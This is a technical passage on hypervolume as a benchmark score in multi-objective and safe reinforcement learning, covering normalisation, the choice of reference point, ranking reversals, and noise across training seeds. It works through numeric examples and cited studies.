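| Range of the best known frontier | HV after rescaling each axis to run from 0 to 1 over $F^*$, with the reference at 0 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Ratio to the best known hypervolume | HV divided by the HV of $F^*$ | 0.857 | 0.679 |

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Driven Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Conditional Computation*, use a fixed box for routing and packing problems. They publish the reference and ideal points for every problem and apply the same pair to all methods. For a delivery problem in which a salesman must keep two different tour lengths short, the ideal point is (0, 0). No tour has zero length, so no method can score 1. The best scores in their main experiments range from about 0.36 on one packing problem to 0.71 on the salesman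 problem with 100 stops, but a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that a method achieves 71% of what is possible. The difference between these scores depends on how tightly each box fits, so it is weak evidence of which problem is harder.

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, take the box from the best known frontier instead. For a frontier of return and cost, their rescaling is

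$$R' = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}, \qquad c' = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}},$$

where the minima and maxima are those of $F^*$. They present this as a way to remove the dependence on an arbitrary reference point. It does spare the evaluator a choice, but it still uses a reference point, namely the worst return and the worst cost found on the best known frontier, called the nadir point. In the example, the nadir point has cost 20 and return 10. B's best policy also has a cost of 20, so its rectangle has no width, and B scores 0 despite having the highest return of all. Policies at the two ends of the best known frontier always lose their area in this way. With 25 settings per method the effect would usually be milder than with two.

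The third formula divides by the hypervolume of the best known frontier, measured from the same reference point. Here that hypervolume is 280. Zhang, Hassan and colleagues (*In-Context Multi-Objective Optimization*, 2025) use the ratio as the reward when training a model to choose the next experiment in a search. Their training problems are synthetic, so they can compute the true frontier and the denominator is exact. Jiang and colleagues compute the ratio on resource allocation problems small enough to enumerate every possible allocation, and report raw hypervolume on larger problems.

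Nobody can enumerate the policies of a simulated robot, so in safe reinforcement learning the denominator has to come from pooled results. A ratio of 1 then means only that a method does as well as all the tested methods together. The denominator also grows when a new method does well. If a third method contributed a policy with cost 10 and return 20, the pooled hypervolume would rise from 280 to 360, and A's ratio would fall from 0.857 to 0.667 even though A had not changed. A fixed box avoids this, so it is better for scores that later papers will cite.

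Teoh and colleagues combine the second and third formulas. They rescale both axes, then divide each method's hypervolume by that of the best known frontier, because the shape of the frontier determines how much of the box any method can cover. A method can cover more of the box when the frontier bulges towards the ideal point than when it sags towards the reference point.

All of these uses come from general multi-objective problems. In safe reinforcement learning, Spoor and colleagues and Wagner and colleagues plot frontiers but do not compute a hypervolume from them. These examples are too few to show how common normalised hypervolume is in safe reinforcement learning.

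### Changing the units cannot change the ranking

Teoh and colleagues justify normalising partly by claiming that raw hypervolume favours objectives with larger magnitudes. If this were true within a single task, an evaluator could change which method wins by reporting return in different units.

Suppose someone multiplies every return by a positive number $k$, including the reference return. Each policy keeps its place in the order, so the best return at every cost limit becomes $kR^*(c)$, and the new hypervolume is

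$$\int_{c_{\min}}^{c_{\text{ref}}} \max\big(kR^*(c) - kR_{\text{ref}},\, 0\big)\, dc \;=\; k \cdot \mathrm{HV}.$$

Multiplying all rewards by $k$ makes every rectangle $k$ times as tall, and multiplying all costs by $k$ makes every rectangle $k$ times as wide. Either change multiplies every method's score by $k$. Adding a constant to an axis shifts all the rectangles without changing their areas. In the example, A's score is 1.26 times B's whether cost is in steps, seconds or hours.

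The claim is therefore wrong for a ranking of methods on one task, provided the reference point is rescaled with the axis. An evaluator can change the ranking by rescaling the returns but not the reference return, or by placing the reference point much farther away on one axis than on the other. In both cases, the ranking depends on the distance to the reference point relative to the spread of the policies. With a weighted sum such as return minus $\lambda$ times cost, by contrast, rescaling one axis without adjusting $\lambda$ can change which policy is best.

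In the results of Teoh and colleagues, however, the ranking changed after normalisation. They tested several algorithms on a simulated humanoid that trades forward speed against energy use. An algorithm called CAPQL had the highest raw hypervolume, about 51,400, compared with 48,600 and 47,800 for two variants of a method called MORL/D. On their normalised ratio, CAPQL came third with 0.31, behind 0.44 and 0.43. Rescaling alone can't have caused the reversal, because it only shifts and stretches each axis. But their procedure also moves the reference point to the nadir point and averages over several test environments, each with its own range. Either change can reorder methods, and the published averages don't show which one did so here.

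Normalisation matters when hypervolumes are averaged over tasks. The hypervolume agent of Van Moffaert and colleagues scored about 1,040 on Deep Sea Treasure and about 24 million on a car-driving task with three objectives. The average is about 12 million, and even a perfect result on Deep Sea Treasure would barely change it. The reference point for the driving task was (−350, −250, −500). If zero is the best possible value on all three axes, the box between the reference point and the best point has a volume of 43.75 million. Dividing the driving score by this volume gives 0.55, which can be averaged with other normalised scores.

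Normalising doesn't necessarily narrow the relative gap between scores for different tasks. Teoh and colleagues report results for one algorithm on default and hard versions of a task with a simulated running robot. Its raw hypervolume was about 2.5 times as high in the default version as in the hard one. This ratio was 3.1 after they rescaled the axes, and 2.6 after they also divided by the best known hypervolume. The normalised scores are still easier to read because they lie between 0 and 1.

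### Agreement with dominance

One method's frontier dominates another's if its best return is at least as high at every cost limit and higher at one or more. The dominating method always has the larger hypervolume, as long as the difference occurs inside the box. Friedrich and colleagues call this property strict Pareto compliance and describe hypervolume as the only common indicator that has it.

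If $R^*_X(c) \ge R^*_Y(c)$ everywhere, the area under X's staircase includes all the area under Y's. Suppose X is also strictly better at some cost $c_0$. Y's staircase stays flat for at least a short stretch to the right of $c_0$, and X's never falls, so X remains ahead over that whole stretch. The gap therefore has width as well as height, and X's area is larger.

A method with a lower score therefore can't dominate one with a higher score, except outside the box. For the same reason, adding another policy never lowers a method's score.

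A higher hypervolume doesn't imply dominance. A's hypervolume is 50 higher than B's, yet B is the better choice for any cost limit of 20 or more. Breaking the difference down by cost limit shows where each is better.

| Cost limit | Best return, A | Best return, B | Difference in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 10 | none | +50 |
| 10 to 15 | 10 | 8 | +10 |
| 15 to 20 | 14 | 8 | +30 |
| 20 to 25 | 14 | 22 | −40 |

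Most of A's lead comes from limits that B can't meet. If the last column never changed sign, one method would dominate the other inside the box, and the only new information from the hypervolume would be the size of the lead.

The size of a lead doesn't reliably show whether it holds at every limit. If A's second policy is replaced with one that has the same cost and a return of 14.1, the resulting method scores 241. It dominates A with a lead of 1, while A leads B by 50 without dominating it. Publishing the two staircases along with the scores lets readers check whether a lead holds at every limit.

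### What lies between the points

So far, a user with a cost limit of 12 has had to choose A's policy with cost 5, because the next one has cost 15. If the limit applies to average cost, the user can get a higher return by choosing randomly between the two policies before each episode, as in the previous section. Using the policy with cost 15 in 70% of episodes and the policy with cost 5 in the rest gives an average cost of 12 and an average return of 12.8, instead of 10. Mixing policies replaces the staircase with the lowest curve that passes on or above every point and never becomes steeper as cost rises.

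In the example, mixing removes A's lead. It adds a triangle of area 10 × 4 / 2 = 20 to A's hypervolume and one of area 10 × 14 / 2 = 70 to B's, so both total 260, or 0.416 after normalising. B gains more because its two policies differ more in return.

Adding a policy that stands still also changes the comparison. Suppose this policy has a return of 0 and a cost of 0, which is realistic if the robot doesn't start in a hazard. On the staircase it adds no area for either method, because its return equals the reference return. With mixing, it lets users meet cost limits below a method's lowest cost. A's area rises to 285. B's rises to 330, since users can now alternate between standing still and B's policy with cost 20, which yields a return of 11 instead of 8 at an average cost of 10. B now ranks above A, reversing the earlier order without any new training.

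Teoh and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical result by Lu and colleagues that supports the geometry. In a fixed environment, the combinations of expected values that randomised policies can reach form a convex set, meaning that every point on a line between two reachable points is also reachable. So, in principle, a single policy that randomises its actions could achieve the same expected values as the coin toss.

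Whether mixing is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. A warehouse that pays for minor scrapes out of a yearly budget can mix freely. A regulator who requires every robot to stay below an average cost of 10 in each episode type would object to a robot that runs half its episodes at a cost of 20. The straight lines apply only to averages over all episodes. For a mixture, an average over the worst episodes, such as CVaR, can lie above the line.

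The choice also affects how much the score depends on the number of settings in a sweep. Suppose a method's true frontier is a straight line from the reference return at zero cost up to a higher return at the reference cost, and the evaluator measures policies at equally spaced costs, including both ends. With $n$ gaps between the policies, the staircase misses a fraction $1/n$ of the true area. It misses a quarter with five settings and about 4% with 25. A method with a finer sweep would therefore score higher than an identical one with a coarser sweep.

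Fan and colleagues saw a similar effect. On their smallest travelling salesman problem, they had the model solve mirrored copies of each map and kept the best tours. The hypervolume fell slightly, from 0.6275 to 0.6270, even though the extra attempts should only have helped. They explain that these attempts improved individual solutions but probably left fewer distinct trade-offs, so the set covered less area.

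For a benchmark, the staircase seems the safer main score, since it counts only policies that somebody has trained and measured. An evaluator can compute the mixed score from the same data without further training and report it alongside. Evaluators who apply the trapezoid rule to a plotted frontier, or integrate a smoothed curve, assume that the values between the points are achievable, and they should say so. When the staircase and the mixed score rank two methods differently, as they do for A and B, the ranking depends on whether users may mix policies.

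## Choosing the reference point and testing the ranking against it

The scores of 240 for method A and 190 for method B use a reference point with a cost of 25 and a return of 0. Raising the reference cost to 50 puts B ahead, 740 to 590. An evaluator who picks the reference point after seeing the results can therefore sometimes choose which method wins. Simple algebra shows how far the point must move to change the ranking.

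### How the area grows as the point moves away

Suppose the reference point has a higher cost and a lower return than every policy. Raising the reference cost by $x$ adds a strip of width $x$ to the right of each method's staircase. No policy has a cost in that strip, so the best return throughout it is the method's highest return, $R_{\max}$. The area of the strip is $x(R_{\max} - R_{\text{ref}})$.

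Lowering the reference return by $y$ adds a strip along the bottom. It runs from the method's lowest cost, $c_{\min}$, to the reference cost, so its area is $y(c_{\text{ref}} - c_{\min})$. Moving both coordinates also adds a corner of area $xy$:

$$\mathrm{HV}_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{HV}_{\text{old}} + x\,(R_{\max} - R_{\text{ref}}) + y\,(c_{\text{ref}} - c_{\min}) + xy .$$

The corner is the same for every method, so only the two strips can affect the ranking. Raising the reference cost favours the method with the highest return, and lowering the reference return favours the method with the lowest cost. The policies between these two extremes add nothing to either strip. If the reference cost is high enough, hypervolume ranks methods by their highest return alone.

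Method A has a highest return of 14 and a lowest cost of 5. For B, these are 22 and 10. Starting from the reference point with cost 25 and return 0,

$$\text{A's lead} = 50 - 8x + 5y .$$

| Reference cost | Reference return | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 240 | 190 |
| 31.25 | 0 | 327.5 | 327.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 590 | 740 |
| 50 | −30 | 1,940 | 1,940 |

The methods tie at a reference cost of 31.25. At 50, B leads by 150, and A would lead again only if the reference return fell below −30.

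Both effects make sense if we read the score as the average return of a user with a random cost limit. Raising the reference cost adds users whose limits are loose enough to allow every policy, so they all choose the one with the highest return. Lowering the reference return increases the penalty for limits that no policy meets, which puts B at a disadvantage because it has no policy for limits between 5 and 10.

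Normalising doesn't change any of this, because the evaluator divides both areas by the area of the same box, but it does change the scores. With an ideal cost of 0 and an ideal return of 25, A's normalised hypervolume rises from 0.384 to 0.472 when the reference cost doubles, although A is no better. Scores from different reference points are therefore not comparable. Friedrich and colleagues make a similar complaint about search algorithms that move the reference point as they run, calling the freedom to choose it "often unwanted".

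### How end points vanish as the point moves in

The strip formula fails once some policies lie outside the box. The area then grows with the reference cost at a rate equal to the best return available at that cost, minus the reference return. With a reference return of 0, A's lead rises from 60 at a reference cost of 15 to 90 at 20. It then falls to 50 at 25 because B's best policy enters the box at 20.

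A tight reference point can reduce a method's hypervolume to zero. With the nadir point of the pooled frontier (cost 20, return 10) as the reference, the frontier's highest-cost policy and its lowest-return policy add no area, because each equals the reference on one axis. Only A's policy with cost 15 and return 14 adds any, so A scores (20 − 15) × (14 − 10) = 20 and B scores zero.

A zero of this kind means only that B's one policy on the pooled frontier is an end point, so B's policies may still be useful.

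### Three winners on one task

The same thing happens with trained policies. Spoor and colleagues report average returns and costs on the level-1 goal task for PPO with a fixed multiplier, with the simple multiplier update and with the PID update. The scores below are new calculations from their averages, using two policies per method, one trained for a cost limit of 10 and one for a limit of 25.

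| Method | Cost and return, limit 10 | Cost and return, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 8.49 and 5.80 | 25.48 and 23.80 |
| Simple update | 9.06 and 6.62 | 25.52 and 22.83 |
| PID update | 27.47 and 22.34 | 30.84 and 24.73 |

With a reference return of 0, the hypervolumes are as follows.

| Reference cost | Fixed multiplier | Simple update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 0 |
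| 25 | 95.8 | 105.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 444.1 | 439.5 | 301.8 |
| 50 | 682.1 | 667.8 | 549.1 |
| 200 | 4,252 | 4,092 | 4,259 |

Each method ranks first at some reference cost. The simple update ranks first up to about 35.3, where the fixed multiplier overtakes it. The PID update has zero hypervolume at a reference cost of 25 because both of its policies have higher costs than that. But it has the highest return of the three, so it passes the simple update at about 112 and the fixed multiplier at about 193. An evaluator who set the reference cost to 1,000, the number of steps in an episode in the original experiments, would rank the PID update first.

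A reference cost of 25, the customary limit, excludes all three policies trained for that limit, which make up half of the set. Each ended above 25, two of them by only about half a unit. The comparison at 25 uses one low-return policy from each of the other two methods. Tracking the limit slightly better would add little hypervolume. If the fixed multiplier's second policy had cost 24.5 instead of 25.48, it would add a rectangle half a unit wide and 18 high, or 9 points.

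Spoor and colleagues recommend two cost limits for this task, and the ranking depends on which one is used as the reference cost. The simple update is ahead at 15, and the fixed multiplier is ahead at 40. Spoor and colleagues chose these limits from the slope of the frontier, which doesn't show how much cost a user would tolerate, so it gives no reason to prefer either one as the reference cost.

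None of these differences between the simple update and the fixed multiplier is large enough to establish which ranks higher. The gap is 9.8 at a reference cost of 25 and 14.3 at 50, with standard errors of about 21 and 27, respectively, counting only the variation in return and treating runs as independent. The reference cost at which their ranking flips is also uncertain. Past a cost of 25.52, the gap changes by only 0.97 per unit of reference cost, so an error of 21 in the gap could move the crossing by about 20 units. The PID update's zero at a reference cost of 25 is more reliable, because its lower-cost policy averaged a cost of 27.47 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of only 2.13.

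### Reversals and near misses in published work

Moving the reference point can reverse a hypervolume ranking. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (Li, Chen and Yao, 2020) gives a small example from software engineering, where researchers use search algorithms to balance goals such as test coverage and running time. It compares two sets of solutions to a problem with two objectives, both to be minimised. One set contains only the extremes, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other contains four points between them, (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With the reference point at (6, 6), the extremes have a hypervolume of 11 and the inner points 19. With the reference point at (11, 11), the extremes have 96 and the inner points 94.

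For a reference point at $(r, r)$ beyond all the points, the extremes score $r^2 - 25$ and the inner points score $r^2 - 2r - 5$. The scores are equal at $r = 10$, and the extremes score higher for any larger $r$. The extremes include the best value on each axis, so they gain more area than the inner points as the reference point moves outward. The inner points offer more compromises, but the area these add does not grow with $r$.

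In one reinforcement learning study, the original reference point made comparison nearly impossible. Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator*, trained agents in simulation to set the 197 accelerating cavities of a particle accelerator at Jefferson Lab. The agents had to keep the beam's energy gain close to a target while minimising both the heat released and the rate of emergency shutdowns. Each agent took a weighting of these two objectives as an input, so one agent could trace a whole frontier.

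The standard algorithm, TD3, scored zero because its settings lay beyond the reference point used in an earlier study. Colen and colleagues then chose a new reference point of 2,800 watts and 5.5 shutdowns per hour, and an ideal point of 2,380 watts and 0.5 shutdowns per hour. On a scale where the full box between these points is 100, TD3 scored 36.34, and their own method, which learns a simple equation for the energy gain, scored 60.42.

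Colen and colleagues disclose the change and explain it, and the new score is more informative than a zero. Their method leads TD3 under the new bounds, and TD3 could hardly have led under the old ones with a score of zero, so the change did not determine which method ranked first. But the size of the lead depends on bounds chosen after the results were known. The new bounds may also exclude one end of the trade-off. In separate experiments, agents trained only to reduce heat ended with about 7 to 9 shutdowns per hour, well beyond the new reference of 5.5. Frontier points with that many shutdowns would add nothing to the hypervolume.

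Moving the reference point can also shrink a method's lead without changing its rank. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, compress a large number of rewards into a few before training. They tested their method on a traffic light task with 16 objectives, one for the waiting time on each incoming lane. They placed the reference point at −10,000 on every axis after noticing that most frontier points fell within the region it bounds after early exploration, then repeated the comparison at −20,000 and −40,000. Their method came first all three times, but the ratio of its hypervolume to the runner-up's fell from 8.6 to 2.5 and then to 1.5.

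The ratio shrinks because every method fills a large share of the box when the reference point is far away. If zero waiting is the best possible value, the leading method fills about 17% of the box at the nearest point and 68% at the farthest, while the runner-up goes from 2% to 44%. The order is reassuring, but only for the direction tested. Park and Sung moved all 16 coordinates outwards together, and for A and B that is not the direction most likely to change the ranking. Moving both coordinates by the same amount changes A's lead by 3 per unit, while moving the reference cost alone changes it by 8.

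In their second task, landing a simulated spacecraft, one coordinate of the reference point has a clear meaning. The landing reward is positive for a safe landing and negative for a crash, and they set its reference value to 0 in both tests. A policy whose landing reward is 0 or less therefore adds no volume, however little fuel it burns. The other four coordinates, set to −100 in the first test and −150 in the second, have no such interpretation.

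### Conventions for setting the point

Li and colleagues found no consensus on where to put the reference point when the user has no clear preference. The most common rules start at the nadir of the pooled frontier and move outwards by some share of the frontier's range on each axis. The choice of share alone can reverse the ranking of A and B, whose pooled frontier spans 15 units of cost and 12 of return.

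| Rule | Reference cost | Reference return | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadir | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Nadir plus a tenth of the range | 21.5 | 8.8 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Nadir plus half the range | 27.5 | 4 | 185 | 175 |
| Nadir plus the full range | 35 | −2 | 440 | 460 |
| Worst values over all policies | 20 | 8 | 50 | 0 |
| Fixed constant | 25 | 0 | 240 | 190 |

Adding a tenth of the range is common practice, according to Li and colleagues. It gives the end points only a little area. For example, the rectangle for B's best policy is only 1.5 units wide. Li and colleagues suggest adding the full range when the user prefers extreme solutions. In their example with the two extremes and four inner points, this puts the reference point at (10, 10), where the two sets tie.

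The half in the table comes from a more recent rule that Li and colleagues describe. With two objectives and $n$ points, the rule sets the share at $1/(n-1)$, so the three points on the pooled frontier here give one half. On a straight frontier with evenly spaced points, this makes the step beyond the nadir equal to the gap between neighbouring points, so removing an end point reduces the area as much as removing an inner one. This is a sensible target, but real frontiers are neither straight nor evenly spaced. The share also depends on the size of the sweep, and would be about 4% with 25 points.

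Another rule sets the reference point at the worst return and the worst cost found in any run of any method. No policy can then lie outside the box, but failed runs can set the scale. Suppose one setting of method A breaks down during training and ends with a cost of 60 and a return of 5. Every other policy dominates it, so it adds no area. But it moves the reference point from cost 20 and return 8 to cost 60 and return 5. A led B by 50 to 0 before the move, and B leads A by 710 to 455 after it. Li and colleagues warn that a reference point this far away may overemphasise the end points.

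Setting the reference point from random samples avoids relying on the methods under comparison. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (Tang, Liang and Li, 2026) adopted this approach after trying a reference point based on the pooled nadir. The gap between algorithms on the largest problems was so wide that only the best one scored above zero. The paper instead generated random solutions, removed the dominated ones, and set the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the nadir of the remaining solutions. Any algorithm that clearly beats random guessing on the objectives then has a hypervolume above zero.

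In safe reinforcement learning, the equivalent would be to run randomly initialised policies. This might work for the reference return but could set the reference cost too low, because a random policy is often bad at the task without being dangerous, unlike a random route through a list of cities, which is bad on every measure of distance. On the velocity tasks, a robot that falls over at once may never reach the speed limit. The sampled reference cost could then be close to zero, which would exclude nearly every trained policy.

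A fixed constant is the simplest option and the best for comparing results between papers, provided that everyone uses the same one. However, a constant chosen for older problems may not suit newer ones. Colen and colleagues first used bounds from an earlier study, which worked on three smaller problems but gave TD3 a hypervolume of zero on the full accelerator. A constant can also hide a choice made after looking at the data, as in the traffic light example.

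The remaining convention bases the reference cost on a limit from outside the experiment, such as a safety standard, an insurance contract or an operator's budget for damage. If nobody would deploy a robot with an average cost above 30, then the area to the right of 30 covers policies that nobody would use. This is the only convention here that gives the reference cost a meaning for the user, but benchmark limits seldom have such a basis, and the customary limit of 25 does not.

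### When a new method changes the order of the old ones

Any rule that computes the reference point from the results makes each method's score depend on the other methods in the comparison. Suppose the evaluator uses the pooled nadir plus a tenth of the range, which gives A a score of 45.8 and B a score of 19.8. A third method is then added with a single policy that has a cost of 40 and a return of 30. No other policy dominates it, so it extends the pooled frontier, which raises the nadir cost to 40 and moves the reference point to cost 43.5 and return 8.

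A now scores 191 and B scores 329, so their order has reversed, although nobody retrained either method and the new method may not interest anyone. If the reference point had been fixed at cost 25 and return 0, the new method would have scored zero and the other scores would not have changed.

Adding a method at the safe end has the opposite effect. A robot that never moves, with no return and no cost, would lower the nadir return to 0, which would favour the method with the lowest cost. Li and colleagues recommend removing solutions that no user would want before computing any indicator. Their example is a test suite with zero cost and zero coverage. This also applies to a stationary robot, unless standing still is a real option for the user.

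Other indicators have this problem too. Li and colleagues compare two solution sets by inverted generational distance, the average distance from points on a pooled frontier to the nearest solution in a set. The first set scored better at first, with 1.41 against 2.12 (lower is better), but worse after a third set joined the pool, with 1.82 against 1.72. With hypervolume, the evaluator can at least avoid this problem by fixing the reference point independently of the results.

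### A procedure

The evaluator should fix the reference point before the first run in the comparison and publish it with the reason for each coordinate. The best choice for the cost coordinate is the highest average cost that any intended user would tolerate. If the task has no such limit, the cost of a policy trained without any constraint is a reasonable substitute, as it is for the top of a sweep. The evaluator can measure that cost in a separate pilot experiment, so that adding methods later doesn't change it.

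The reference return should reflect what happens when no policy meets a user's limit. If the user switches the robot off, the reference return is the return of a robot that does nothing. If an idle robot also causes losses, such as missed deliveries, the evaluator should subtract those losses, expressed in units of return. They can be hard to estimate, but an evaluator who leaves the reference return at zero is assuming that there are none.

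A policy whose cost equals the highest tolerable limit adds no area, even though a user with that limit could deploy it. This is appropriate if users' limits are spread over the whole range below that maximum. If nearly everyone has the maximum as their limit, the evaluator should compare the methods' best returns at that limit instead of their areas.

If all of a method's policies still fall outside the region bounded by the reference point, its hypervolume is zero. The evaluator should report that zero, then add a second score using a more lenient reference point, labeled as chosen after seeing the results. Replacing the first score would hide that the method had no policy in the region the evaluator cared about when the experiment began.

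The next step is to compute the ranking over a range of reference points, which needs no further training, only repeated calls to the hypervolume function. The range should run from the strictest to the loosest plausible value of users' highest limit. If the loss from an idle robot is uncertain, the evaluator should also vary the reference return. Changing one coordinate at a time shows which assumption a method's lead depends on.

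Finally, the evaluator should publish the crossing values. Beyond all the policies, the strip formula gives them directly. If A leads B by $L$ at reference cost $c_{\text{ref}}$, and B has the higher maximum return, the two methods tie at

$$c_{\text{tie}} = c_{\text{ref}} + \frac{L}{R_{\max}^{B} - R_{\max}^{A}} .$$

For A and B, the crossing is at a reference cost of 25 + 50/8 = 31.25. Each unit the reference return falls below 0 raises the crossing by 5/8 of a unit of cost. When some policies lie outside the box, the evaluator can find the crossings by computing both scores on a fine grid of reference costs.

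Comparing the frontiers' end points is a quick way to check whether the ranking is stable. If the leading method has both the highest return and the lowest cost, moving the reference point outward cannot reverse the ranking. On the goal task, the fixed multiplier has a higher maximum return and a lower minimum cost than the simple update, so its lead at reference costs above 35.3 can only grow as the point moves outward. This guarantee does not hold against the PID update, which has a higher maximum return than the fixed multiplier.

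Suppose users of the goal task tolerate average costs of at most 25 to 50, depending on the user. The fixed multiplier and the simple update both rank above the PID update across this range, because the first crossing with it is at a reference cost of about 112. The evaluator should not name a winner between the fixed multiplier and the simple update, because they cross at 35.3, inside the range. For A and B, the evaluator can write that, with a reference return of 0, A leads for reference costs between 25 and 31.25 and B leads above that. Readers can then find the ranking for their own highest tolerable cost, such as 28 or 40.

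## Dealing with seeds, noise and averages over tasks

Two training runs of the same method at the same setting rarely end at the same return and cost, because each run starts from a different seed, a number that fixes its random choices, and is measured over a limited number of test episodes. On the goal task in the previous section, the simple update's lead over the fixed multiplier at a reference cost of 25 was less than half its standard error. An evaluator has to decide how to combine results from different seeds into one score and how large a lead must be to count.

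### Three hypervolumes from the same runs

Suppose an evaluator trains one method at a tight and a loose cost limit, with three seeds at each limit. The reference point has a cost of 25 and a return of 0.

| Seed | Cost and return, tight limit | Cost and return, loose limit | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 7 | 15 and 11 | 180 |
| 2 | 7 and 9 | 17 and 17 | 226 |
| 3 | 12 and 14 | 22 and 20 | 200 |
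| Averaged points | 8 and 10 | 18 and 16 | 212 |

Averaging the points and then computing one hypervolume gives 212. Computing a hypervolume for each seed and averaging the three gives 202. Pooling all six policies into a single frontier gives 274.

The first number suits an operator who trains every robot in a fleet with a different seed and has a cost limit for the fleet's average. The second suits someone who runs the sweep once, measures the policies and picks the best one within their limit. The third suits someone who runs the sweep three times and keeps the best policies. Pooled hypervolume grows with the number of seeds, so it is only comparable between methods with the same number of seeds. Here it rises from 202 for one seed to an average of 251 for two and 274 for three.

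The choice can change the ranking. A competing method whose three runs all end at the same points, with a hypervolume of 207, ranks above this method on the average of per-seed hypervolumes but below it on the other two.

For a single policy inside the box, the first two quantities differ by the covariance between cost and return across seeds:

$$\text{average of per-seed HV} = \text{HV of the averaged point} - \mathrm{Cov}(c, R).$$

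If the seeds with higher cost also earn more, as in the table, averaging the points first gives the larger area.

When runs fall close to the reference cost, the average of per-seed hypervolumes can also differ from the hypervolume of the seed averages. In Spoor and colleagues' results on the goal task, the fixed multiplier's second policy has an average cost of 25.48, just above a reference cost of 25, with a standard deviation of 1.82 across seeds. If the costs are normally distributed, about 40% of the policy's runs fall below 25, and they would add about 9 to the fixed multiplier's average per-seed hypervolume. The simple update's costs vary much less, so it would gain only about 1. Its lead would then shrink from 9.8 to about 1.4, assuming that a run's cost is unrelated to its return.

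Published studies average over runs either before or after computing the frontier or hypervolume. Spoor and colleagues average over ten seeds before drawing a frontier. *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (2026) computes a hypervolume for each run, then reports the average and standard error. It uses 30 runs in one experiment and only three in another, which it labels preliminary.

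For a benchmark, the average of per-seed hypervolumes seems the best main score, because many users will run a sweep only once. However, seed 1 at the tight limit and seed 1 at the loose limit share only their starting random numbers, so pairing them is arbitrary. The evaluator can instead average over all nine combinations, which gives 197 here. A method like RCDT, which accepts the limit at run time, avoids this problem because each seed produces a whole frontier.

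### Why a frontier keeps lucky results

Deleting dominated policies keeps the ones with good measurements, some of which are due to luck. If five policies are equally good and their measurements have independent, normally distributed noise, the best measurement is about 1.16 standard deviations too good on average. With 25 policies, it is about 1.97 standard deviations too good.

Suppose 25 policies all have a true cost of 10 and a true return of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 on each axis. Their true hypervolume is 150, but the highest measured return is about 13.9, and that policy's rectangle alone covers 209 on average. Removing the dominated policies leaves 3.8 points on average (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/25), so a control that has no effect can still produce an apparent frontier.

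*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) combined the frontiers of ten noisy runs on simulated physics experiments, then measured the same solutions again. Each solution's results varied between measurements, and the combined frontier consisted of the most favorable ones. At higher noise levels, the frontiers looked reasonable, but new measurements failed to reproduce them.

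Selection can make noisier measurements look like better performance. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, added increasing noise to one fixed set of solutions. A variant of inverted generational distance, where lower is better, improved from 6.42 to 4.23. Another version, in which a user chooses by the noisy values and the choice is scored by its true values, worsened from 6.44 to 8.32.

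Adding points never lowers the hypervolume, so testing a method at more settings can give it a higher score even without noise. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of settings for each method and, when results are noisy, the same number of seeds and test episodes.

A policy that happened to get easy test episodes will look worse when retested, but a policy from a lucky training run really is better, and a user can keep it. The next training run at that setting will probably be worse, though, so a claim about the method needs new training seeds as well as new test episodes.

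### Choosing on one set of episodes and scoring on another

The remedy, as with checkpoints, is to choose the frontier using one set of episodes and compute its hypervolume from another. The following example uses measurements of three policies.

| Policy | Cost and return, first episodes | Cost and return, new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 and 10 | 6 and 9 |
| Q | 10 and 15 | 12 and 12 |
| R | 15 and 14 | 14 and 15 |

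In the first episodes, Q dominates R, so the frontier consists of P and Q and has a hypervolume of 275. In the new episodes, the hypervolume of P and Q is 210. Recomputing the frontier from the new episodes with R included would give 243, but a user who relied on the first measurements would have discarded R.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describe this mistake in tuning machine learning models. A method could exploit it by returning as many candidates as possible, with the winners then selected on the test data. Even among the chosen candidates, one may dominate another on the test data. They therefore compute an optimistic hypervolume, which assumes that users end up with the better of the two, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the worse. They call one method better only if its pessimistic score exceeds the other's optimistic score.

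One experiment tested this with a linear model and a random forest on a credit data set, trading precision against recall. Going from 200 to 500 candidates raised the linear model's hypervolume on the selection data from 0.6330 to 0.6340, but on new data its optimistic score fell from 0.5994 to 0.5918 and its pessimistic score from 0.5860 to 0.5641. The rule ranked the linear model above the random forest after 50 candidates and below it after 200, and gave no winner after 100 or 500.

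Even the score of 210 is slightly too high. A user with a cost limit of 11 would choose Q, because its cost was first measured as 10, and would then exceed the limit. The staircase instead counts P's return for that user. Counting zero for such users lowers the score to 192. Branke left a version of hypervolume for noisy problems to future work, and this way of counting is one candidate.

In safe reinforcement learning, evaluating a trained policy again takes little compute compared with training it. A training run by Spoor and colleagues took 35 million steps, so another 100 episodes of 1,000 steps would add only about 0.3%. Repeated evaluation still uses budget that a search could use for new candidates, as *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) notes.

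### What a careful comparison supports

Hou and colleagues report uncertainty in both return and risk when comparing BCPPO with other methods. They ran five seeds for each method and task, 175 runs in total. No method dominates BCPPO on any task when results are averaged over seeds. They also resampled the seeds to obtain 95% intervals, which favour BCPPO on both return and risk in only three of the 30 comparisons, those with FOCOPS and WCSAC on Push and with WCSAC on Ant. They used their own reproduction of WCSAC, a published method, and decline to generalise from its failures.

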